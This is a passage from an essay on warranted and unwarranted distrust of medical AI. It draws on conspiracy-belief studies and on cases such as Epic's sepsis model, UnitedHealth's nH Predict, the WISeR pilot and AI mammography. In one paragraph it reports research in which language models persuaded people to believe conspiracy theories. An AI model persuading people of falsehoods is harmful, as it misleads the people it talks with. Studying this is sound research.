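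Medical AI differs from these products in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effects. A sepsis alert runs without instructions from the patient, like the more autonomous version of ShopWise, but the hospital and the patient both want to catch the infection. Claims software can be both autonomous and opposed to the policyholder's interests, so if the results carry over, it should attract more conspiracy beliefs than the alert. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either kind of software. Their participants imagined using an invented app that didn't affect anyone's health.

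The descriptions of autonomy also raised privacy worries, because an app that works without its users' input has to get its information some other way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test of autonomy relied on these worries, so they can't say whether people would react the same way to software that makes decisions by itself but collects no additional data.

### How much conspiracy mentality explains

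Stein and colleagues tested whether people who are prone to believing in conspiracies also dislike AI. They first developed a 12-statement questionnaire on people's thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour towards AI in general. In their third study, 298 Americans answered it along with questions about personality, including five statements that measure conspiracy mentality. One of these is that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities.

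Stein and colleagues found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality had a more negative attitude to AI. The correlation was −0.22, and the standardised estimate was also −0.22 after they adjusted for age, gender and eight other personality traits, including agreeableness and narcissism. Adding conspiracy mentality to their model raised the variation in attitudes it explained from about 10% to 14%.

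The link between conspiracy mentality and dislike of AI is real but small, and most of the variation in attitudes to AI has other sources. A hospital that assumes its critics are conspiracy theorists will usually be wrong. Stein and colleagues say that objections to AI may be justified. They surveyed one group of online workers, two-thirds of them men. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that conspiracy mentality causes the dislike.

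### Statements that a well-informed person might accept

A common weakness of the questionnaires in this research is that some of their statements may be true. One of Zhao and colleagues' conspiracy statements is that "AI technology is being used by governments and corporations to constantly monitor individuals". Someone who agrees because she believes in a secret plan to enslave humanity gets the same score as someone who agrees because she has read about facial recognition and the sale of location data. Stein and colleagues mention the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, as a reason many people wonder about sinister uses of algorithms.

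Zhao and colleagues combined statements like this one with others that are much harder to defend, such as that AI itself collects information to control humanity. They had statistical grounds, since agreement with the two kinds had a correlation of 0.78. This shows that the same people tend to agree with both, which could be because worried people agree with most worrying statements. It can't show that both kinds are unfounded.

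Because of this weakness, some of the rise in "conspiracy belief" in the experiments may reflect a sensible response to what the researchers told participants. People who learn that ShopWise serves the company rather than its users have better reason to think that a corporation is using it to collect their personal information.

The Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale has the same problem. Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed it with 788 Turkish adults recruited through social media and internet forums. Its 30 statements cover global control, disinformation, jobs and human intelligence, the arms race, and relationships. The average answer was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the typical participant leaned towards agreeing. If the scale measured only conspiracy belief, most of this young, well-educated sample would lean towards conspiracy theories.

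Two other results suggest that the scale partly measures ordinary worry. Scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about losing jobs to AI (0.65) than with general conspiracy belief (0.51). People with a graduate education also scored higher than those who had only finished high school (3.75 compared with 3.51), although Lin and colleagues cite research that analytical thinkers are less likely to believe conspiracy theories. More educated people may know more about AI's risks. One statement Lin and colleagues drafted for the scale, that AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans, is a forecast and doesn't involve a secret plot.

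Researchers could separate suspicion from conspiracy belief by asking about the same practice twice, once on its own and once as part of a secret plot. A respondent might believe that insurers use software to refuse claims they should pay, but not that regulators have secretly agreed with insurers to allow it. Researchers could also ask what evidence would change the respondent's mind.

### What changes people's minds

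Attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs long had little success. About half of the interventions in the systematic review *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* used priming, in which a short task puts people in a certain frame of mind before they judge a theory. Ten of the 15 priming interventions had a significant effect, but it was usually small. Warning people about persuasion tactics worked somewhat better, with a Cohen's d between 0.3 and 0.56.

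Arguments about the facts have a better record. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) found in an experiment with 813 Hungarians that rational counterarguments and ridiculing believers both reduced belief, while encouraging empathy with the groups that the theories accuse had no effect. Ridicule would still be a bad choice for a hospital, since many patients who distrust medicine already feel that doctors don't take them seriously. Stasielowicz's analysis of data from 28,000 people, reported by PsyPost, suggests that examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers works better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also helps.

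Few people have the time or knowledge to answer every conspiracy theory with evidence, but a chatbot may. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that answered with evidence chosen for each person's version of the theory. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later. Many people kept some of their belief, but the results count against the view that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs so strong that evidence can't affect them.

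In 2026 the journal Science, which had published the study, warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their exclusion criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

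Other experiments have extended it. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that AI conversations made 1,802 Republicans less confident in claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, and that the strongest deniers of the result changed the most. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied the method to a much older set of beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it just after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when there was little evidence to draw on, and belief still fell. That last result is less reassuring for medical AI, because soon after a hospital's software harms someone, the public doesn't yet know whether the hospital is covering it up. A chatbot that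 reduced suspicion at that stage could be talking people out of a belief that proves correct.

The conversations seem to work mainly through the facts they present. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the effect held when researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Among the many changes they tested, only instructing the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments shrank the effect substantially.

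An AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory. So an AI changing someone's mind is no evidence that the new belief is true. The researchers corrected the false claims afterwards.

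### Whether AI can argue people out of distrusting AI

These conversations mostly concerned subjects in which the AI had no obvious stake, such as assassinations and elections. If a chatbot tells a patient that medical AI isn't part of a plot against her, she has reason to discount the claim even without a conspiracy mentality, just as she would discount an insurer's claim to be honest.

The evidence is mixed on whether people discount an AI's arguments because they come from an AI. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that Costello and colleagues' method worked even for people who strongly distrust AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method worked equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

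Ballot and colleagues got a different result for health. They had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot, which they introduced to some as AI and to others as a person, such as a journalist or a student. The chatbot's instructions were the same in both groups. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. It rose by less than a point in a control group. In the AI group, 12% moved from belief to doubt, compared with 18% in the "human" group and fewer than 1% in the control group.

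People rated the chatbot as less neutral when they knew it was AI, and this seems to explain much of the difference. Ballot and colleagues measured neutrality after the conversation, though, so people may have rated the chatbot as biased because it had failed to persuade them. They also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but had no similar reason to remove people from the AI group. They suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because people may be warier of AI when the subject is health, or may have grown warier of it in general.

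If people find an AI's case about COVID-19 less convincing when they know it comes from AI, the effect could be larger when the subject is AI itself. But the finding that facts account for most of the persuasion suggests a way around this problem, because a patient can check a fact without trusting its source. Suppose she believes that her hospital's software secretly puts patients with poor insurance at the back of the queue. A chatbot could direct her to an outside body's audit of waiting times, which she could read herself or ask someone she trusts to read. If no such audit exists, the chatbot can offer only vague reassurance, however well it argues.

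Someone other than the chatbot could also present the audit. A single tailored message worked in *Just the Facts*, and people in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues were more open to arguments they thought came from a person. The researchers had to deceive them, which a hospital shouldn't do, but it could ask a nurse who has read the audit to go through it with the patient.

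## When distrust of medical AI is warranted

A patient can have good reason to distrust medical software without suspecting a plot. Her distrust is warranted when her evidence supports it, given what she stands to lose. A rule from the sociologist James Coleman helps determine how much evidence is enough.

### How sure a patient needs to be

Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory*, treats the decision to trust as a kind of bet. Suppose p is the chance that a tool will serve a patient well, G is what she gains if it does, and L is what she loses if it fails her. If she relies on the tool, her expected gain is p × G and her expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Relying on it makes sense only if the expected gain is larger. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × G gives the rule:

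p / (1 − p) > L / G

The left side is the odds that the tool serves her, and the right side is what she would lose if it fails divided by what she would gain if it succeeds. If she would lose nine times as much as she would gain, p must be above 0.9, because 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If the loss and the gain are equal, p only has to be above 0.5.

| Loss compared with gain (L/G) | Chance of success needed (p) |
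|---|---|
| Half as large | Above 0.33 |
| Equal | Above 0.5 |
| 4 times as large | Above 0.8 |
| 9 times as large | Above 0.9 |
| 99 times as large | Above 0.99 |

Two people with the same evidence can rightly make different choices about a medical AI tool, because its gains and losses depend on what each would do without it. Suppose an app that checks moles for cancer gives the right advice 85% of the time. One man has an appointment with a dermatologist next week. The app could save him a trip, but a wrong all-clear could lead him to skip the appointment and die of an untreated cancer, so he should keep it. Another man lives hours from the nearest clinic and wouldn't otherwise get the mole checked. The app may catch a cancer that would otherwise be missed, and a wrong all-clear leaves him roughly where he would have been without it, so he should use the app.

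The chance that a tool serves a patient also depends on who operates it. A claims tool may predict recovery times very accurately, but it is unlikely to serve the policyholder if the insurer uses the predictions to cut off care early.

Coleman's rule is about reliance, while distrust is an expectation. Someone may think a tool will probably work and still refuse it because a failure would do so much harm. Here, distrust counts as warranted when the person's evidence supports a chance of failure large enough to make refusal sensible. Many patients never get to refuse, so for them the question is whether refusal would have been sensible if they had been given the choice.

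Coleman's rule for deciding whether to trust can mislead people when the estimates they put into it are wrong. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how people who recruit their friends into network marketing tell stories that present costs as benefits, so that joining looks rational on Coleman's terms. A hospital could do much the same by advertising what its software might do for patients and leaving out how often it fails.

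### Reasonable distrust of a good tool

Distrust can be warranted and still turn out to be mistaken. Suppose two hospitals use the same software to read scans, and an outside audit at each has found that it reads 95% of them correctly, but only one hospital publishes its audit. A patient who would lose nine times as much from a wrong reading as she would gain from a correct one needs the chance of a correct reading to be above 90%. At the hospital that publishes, she has evidence that it is 95% and should accept the software. At the other, she lacks that evidence, so her distrust can be warranted even though the software is just as accurate.

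At the other hospital, she has to guess how accurate the tool is. Say she knows that half of such tools are right 95% of the time and the other half 75%. Her best estimate is the average, 85%, which is too low for her. The hospital hasn't published an audit, and this should lower her estimate further, because hospitals with good audits are more likely to publish them. If 80% of hospitals with good audits publish them and only 20% of those with bad ones do, then four in five unpublished audits are bad. Her estimate falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75%, or 79%.

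She would be wrong about the software, which is as good as the first hospital's, but she has reasoned correctly from what she knows. If the hospital is silent only because its supplier's contract forbids publication, the silence is weaker evidence, and her estimate is closer to 0.85, which is still too low. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that a well-done audit can show whether someone is trustworthy, and so give people reasons to trust or to refuse. Patients who never see the audit can't use it this way.

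The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that sensible people want to place both trust and mistrust where they are deserved, and that people deserve trust in a particular matter if they are reliable, competent and honest. The secretive hospital may well be reliable and competent, but its patients can't see that, and its secrecy gives them a reason to doubt its honesty. Even so, a lecture published by the University of Cambridge points out that we place trust and distrust without guarantees, so we sometimes misplace them.

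Some computer scientists use "warranted" in a slightly different sense. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) connects warranted trust to an AI model's actual trustworthiness, which people can learn about from its reasoning or its behaviour. On that account, a patient's trust in the secretive hospital's software is unwarranted, even though the software is good, because its quality isn't why she trusts it. Jacovi also describes trust in AI as trust that a particular contract, stated or implied, will hold.

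The philosopher Katherine Hawley similarly thought that trust between people differs from mere reliance because the trusted person has made a commitment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. If someone always brings too much lunch to work, a colleague may rely on the leftovers, but he can't complain of betrayal when there are none. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of relying on a bus timetable.

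Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, which would include hospitals and insurers. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that her arguments shift the burden of proof to people who talk of trusting groups, but defends the idea that groups can be trusted. Hospitals and insurers make written commitments, for instance in consent forms and insurance policies, so a patient can at least compare what they do with what they promised.

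### A care programme that measured cost

Patients could have known almost nothing about the American risk tool that predicted health care costs and so underrated the needs of Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using unusual access to the tool's inputs and scores and to patients' later health.

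The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those put forward, instead of 17.7%.

Black patients cost the health system about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed a problem.

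Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the developer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced how much sicker Black patients were than White patients with the same score by 84%. News reports identified the product as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. New York's regulators wrote to the company about it.

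Before 2019, a Black patient couldn't have distrusted this tool in particular, because hospitals didn't tell patients about their scores, and her doctors didn't know about the bias either. If she had been treated worse than other patients, she had some reason to doubt any new system that learned from the hospital's records, and in this case she would have been right. But she couldn't have known from that treatment which tools were biased or by how much.

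The study gave Black patients strong evidence against tools that use cost to measure need. Their distrust of such a tool is warranted unless the hospital shows that it has changed what the tool predicts and checked the results by race. A White patient at the same hospital has much less reason to distrust the tool, since its error worked in her favour.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, also supplies a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

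Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of those cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

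Under Coleman's rule, staff should treat an alert differently from the absence of one. With p at 0.12, about one alert is right for every seven that are wrong, so checking the patient is worthwhile if catching a case of sepsis is worth more than about seven times the trouble of a wasted check. A check takes minutes and untreated sepsis can kill, so a nurse who gets an alert should check the patient.

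The absence of an alert was barely reassuring, since sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without one, compared with 6.6% of all stays. The alerts also took up attention, yet only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the software and had not already received timely antibiotics from staff.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as its customers are supposed to do. A later study of the original model suggests another reason the company's figures differed from the hospital's. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found an area under the curve of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to 0.5 for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The software seems to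 have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and so did little to warn them.

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

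Before the Michigan study, patients had no way to judge the model, and many hospitals had only the company's figures. Patients who knew about the study had good reason to distrust the original version. The overhauled version must be judged separately at each hospital, because a model trained on one hospital's patients may do well there while another hospital's model may not. If a hospital won't tell a patient who asks how many cases the software catches and how many false alarms it raises, she is in the same position as the patient at the secretive hospital. None of this is a reason to avoid the hospital, since doctors and nurses look for sepsis with or without the software.

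### An insurer's prediction of how long patients need care

Claims software is also hard for patients to judge because the insurer holds most of the evidence and may gain from the errors. UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care she will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

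The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit over the tool is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let software make decisions it had promised to leave to clinicians. The company denies this. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson who said the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan.

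InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a STAT report that, according to internal documents, managers set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected. If that is right, the two sides' descriptions could be compatible, because a clinician may sign every decision but have little freedom under such a target to depart from the prediction.

No court has ruled on who is right. The judge threw out several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. That is a commitment in Hawley's sense, and the remaining claims concern whether the company kept it.

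In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, and how much it expected to save. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and how its internal AI board reviewed the tool. It can keep the source code and data private. The order did not resolve whether nH Predict decides coverage.

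Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could raise. One of the losses for which the families want compensation, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), is that members overpaid for a claims review they didn't receive.

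Potter explains that the 90% error rate in the complaint is the share of appeals that succeeded. If only 0.2% of patients appealed, as the plaintiffs say, then 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would recheck the other 99,800. These figures don't establish the true error rate. It is probably below 90%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but the figures don't show that the unchecked refusals were sound.

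Figures for all private Medicare plans are more informative. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, and its members can choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage, instead of the traditional government plan. According to Potter, these private plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Members appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed at least 300,000 refusals, nearly one in ten. Some reversals may have happened because a doctor sent in missing paperwork, and the figures include refusals that involved no algorithm.

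The court cites a US Senate subcommittee investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool, in 2019. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase or that the extra refusals were wrong.

In 2022 a patient like Lokken would not normally have known that the tool existed. A member who gets a refusal today has much more information, and Coleman's rule applies to her because accepting a refusal is a form of reliance. Accepting it saves her the trouble of an appeal, but if the refusal was wrong, she loses the care. If the care is worth 20 times the trouble of appealing, she should accept the refusal only if the chance that it is right is above about 95%. The reversal figures don't justify that much confidence, so distrust of the refusal is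 warranted and she should appeal. She has much weaker grounds for believing that a computer refused her care without any doctor's involvement, which is still an allegation.

### Companies that earn more when Medicare pays less

Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired private companies to review requests for approval and encouraged them to use AI.

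*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes how this works. A doctor can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal, doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients keep their usual right to appeal.

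CMS's aim of reducing unnecessary procedures is reasonable, since they waste money and can harm patients. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe a system full of red tape.

The first reason for distrust is how the companies are paid. They receive a share of the spending they prevent, while Medicare's ordinary contractors receive only the cost of their reviews. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that a company loses its fee for a case if the patient wins on appeal. This deters unjustified refusals only if patients appeal them. If WISeR patients appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage members and won as often, a company would lose its fee on only about one refusal in ten.

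CMS also cuts the companies' pay for poor quality scores, but by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

The records also include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, Hanson reports. New Jersey's reviewer had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Arizona's had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS told Washington's reviewer that its pattern of refusals raised questions about whether it was following the rules. The companies that replied blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

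According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Washington's reviewer refused more than it approved. EFF campaigns against the programme's secrecy, so its summary comes from a critic, but it has published the records. They also show failures in the opposite direction, such as Ohio's reviewer telling CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

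Patients are receiving less of the care the programme covers. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared treatment in the six states with trends elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap was widest in the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

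Delays are better documented. Hanson describes an April survey of 16 hospitals, released by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the programme. The hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

Human review does seem to change some outcomes. In Texas, Cohere Health, which runs the programme there, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved later, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply confirming the first answer. An initial refusal was often not the right final answer, although some requests may have failed only for lack of documents.

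CMS published the payment scheme in July 2025, before the programme began, but patients couldn't read the warning letters until October 2026. The payment scheme alone justified some distrust of a refusal, and the letters and delays justify more. A patient whose doctor gets a refusal should ask the doctor to resubmit or appeal.

The evidence counts mainly against the payment scheme and the rushed launch. A human reviewer paid on the same terms would have the same reason to refuse requests. The software may work well, but patients can't tell because CMS and its contractors have released little information about its accuracy.

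The programme's future is uncertain. In April CMS postponed two of the procedures to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. The programme was still running in early December, under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

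### Breast screening with AI

The evidence on AI-supported mammography is much better than in the other cases, and it favours the software. In the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, published in The Lancet in 2026, the rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

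Other results also support screening with AI. It found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) compared about 460,000 women in Germany screened with and without AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covered a different product and many more clinics.

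A woman in Sweden can look up these results, which don't support the fear that radiologists using this software will miss more cancers. Distrusting it for that reason is unwarranted. Women elsewhere have somewhat less evidence to rely on, because MASAI tested one product at four sites in one part of Sweden, with experienced radiologists, and didn't record women's race or ethnicity. A Black woman in London may reasonably want to know how well a different product reads scans of women like her. The British EDITH trial should provide evidence on this, but it has only just begun.

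Until then, even a patient with weak doubts can sensibly opt out of AI, because two experts would still read her scan. She may also object for reasons the trials didn't test, such as a private company hosting her images, and a count of missed cancers doesn't address that objection.

### What an unwarranted refusal costs

A woman who avoids screening altogether because of AI risks much more. The Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents about 43 deaths from breast cancer, but also leads to treatment for about 129 cancers that would never have caused trouble. The risk of unnecessary treatment can be a sensible reason to decline screening. The use of AI is not, since even the unfavourable end of MASAI's range is about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women at each round, and many interval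 cancers are treatable.

Clinicians can also refuse AI without good reason. After the Michigan study, a doctor might decide that sepsis software is useless and ignore all of it. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) reports on a different system at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they got antibiotics, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for how sick they were.

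The study wasn't a randomised trial, and patients whose doctors respond quickly may differ in other ways. But if quick responses caused even part of the difference, a hospital that ignored these alerts because another company's product had failed would lose lives.

Distrust that one operator has earned can spread to others that haven't earned it. A woman whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for her rehabilitation may turn down an AI scan reader that would have found her tumour. People with the most reason for distrust are the most exposed to this. Medical mistrust is already associated with less cancer screening, and patients whom hospitals have treated badly have more cause to assume the worst about a new tool. They would then be harmed twice, first by the bad treatment and then by avoiding care.

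### Whether the test excuses any refusal

Critics could object that the test can justify any refusal, and so cannot distinguish warranted distrust from unwarranted distrust. A patient can declare that a failure would be unbearable, which makes L enormous and pushes the required p so close to 1 that no evidence would be enough.

The objection leaves out the chance that the alternative fails too. Suppose a woman must choose between software with a chance p₁ of reading her scan correctly and a radiologist with a chance p₂. The value of a correct reading, G, and the loss from a missed cancer, L, are the same for both. The expected value of each option is pG − (1 − p)L, so the difference between them is (p₁ − p₂) × (G + L). A larger L makes the choice matter more but can't change which option is better, so the more she dreads a missed cancer, the more reason she has to choose whichever reader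 misses fewer.

A large L supports a refusal only when the patient has a safer alternative. The man with a dermatologist's appointment and the insurance member who can appeal both have one, but a woman who turns down the AI and goes without a mammogram does not.

The patient's p must also follow from her evidence and change when the evidence changes. If the secretive hospital publishes its audit and she still puts the chance of success at 0.79, her distrust is no longer warranted, unless she has a specific reason to doubt the auditor. Someone who would reject any auditor is reasoning like a conspiracy believer. The evidence must also concern the tool in question, so she can learn almost nothing from UnitedHealth's record on claims about whether a Swedish scan reader finds tumours.

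The test should leave room for differences in values. One patient may consider it a serious loss that a machine listens to her conversation with her doctor, while another may not mind at all, and neither is mistaken about the evidence. A patient may also mind betrayal more than bad luck, and so consider it worse when an insurer breaks its promise that a physician will decide than when an honest doctor makes an error.

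The opposite complaint, that the test asks too much, is stronger. Hardly anyone can put a number on p, least of all someone who is ill. But patients can often find out who profits when the tool is wrong and whether they can challenge its output. Those two questions count against a WISeR refusal and in favour of an NHS mammogram, which agrees with the longer analysis. But this shortcut would have failed for the cost-predicting tool, because the hospital had no obvious wish to deprive Black patients of help and it took researchers with access to the data to find the bias.

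A patient can turn down a scan or opt out of AI for a bad reason or for none, so whether her distrust is warranted matters mainly for how the hospital should respond. If it is unwarranted, the hospital can offer her the evidence she lacks. If it is warranted, the hospital has to publish what it has withheld or change the tool, because persuading her without doing either would leave her worse off.

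## Honest and dishonest ways of raising trust

A hospital that wants patients to trust its scan-reading software could publish an audit, explain how the software works, give it a friendly voice or hire an actor to praise it. Any of these might raise trust, but some would work just as well if the software were bad. This suggests that a way of raising trust is honest if it would fail for a tool that did not deserve trust. Hiring an actor does not meet this standard, because he would read the same script about any product. An audit does if the hospital has to publish it whatever the result, because a bad tool would get a bad audit.

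### How much a method should change a patient's mind

Take again the patient who will accept software only if it has a better than 90% chance of reading her scan correctly. She knows that half of such tools are right 95% of the time and the other half 75%, so her best estimate is 85%. Her hospital then does something to win her trust. How far this should move her depends on how much more often hospitals with good tools can do it than hospitals with bad ones:

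odds that the tool is good, afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a hospital with a good tool can do this ÷ chance that a hospital with a bad one can)

The odds beforehand are 1 to 1. With invented figures, three methods compare as follows.

| What the hospital shows her | Chance if the tool is good | Chance if it is bad | Her new estimate of a correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass in a strict outside audit | 90% | 10% | 93% |
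| A quality label that is easy to get | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| An actor's advertisement | 50% | 50% | 85% |

Only the strict audit should persuade her. If the advertisement raises her confidence above 90%, it has misled her, even if everything in it is true. Her tool may be good, but the advertisement would have made her just as confident in a bad one. Most ways of raising trust also work for some bad tools, so honesty in this sense comes in degrees, and a label is more honest the harder it is for a bad tool to earn.

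Applying the test doesn't require knowing whether the tool is good. A hospital's critics can ask what the hospital could have said if its software had been worse. This partly answers the objection of Piehl and colleagues that talk of "appropriate" trust leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

### True figures that mislead

A simpler rule would be that operators must not lie, but it allows too much. Suppose 10,000 people come for cancer screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, which is the share of people with cancer whom it flags, and a specificity of 95%, which is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. These figures are invented, and they work out like this:

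- Of the 60 people with cancer, it flags 54 and misses 6.
- Of the 9,940 people without cancer, it clears 9,443 and wrongly flags 497.
- It flags 551 people in all, and 54 of them have cancer, which is 9.8%.

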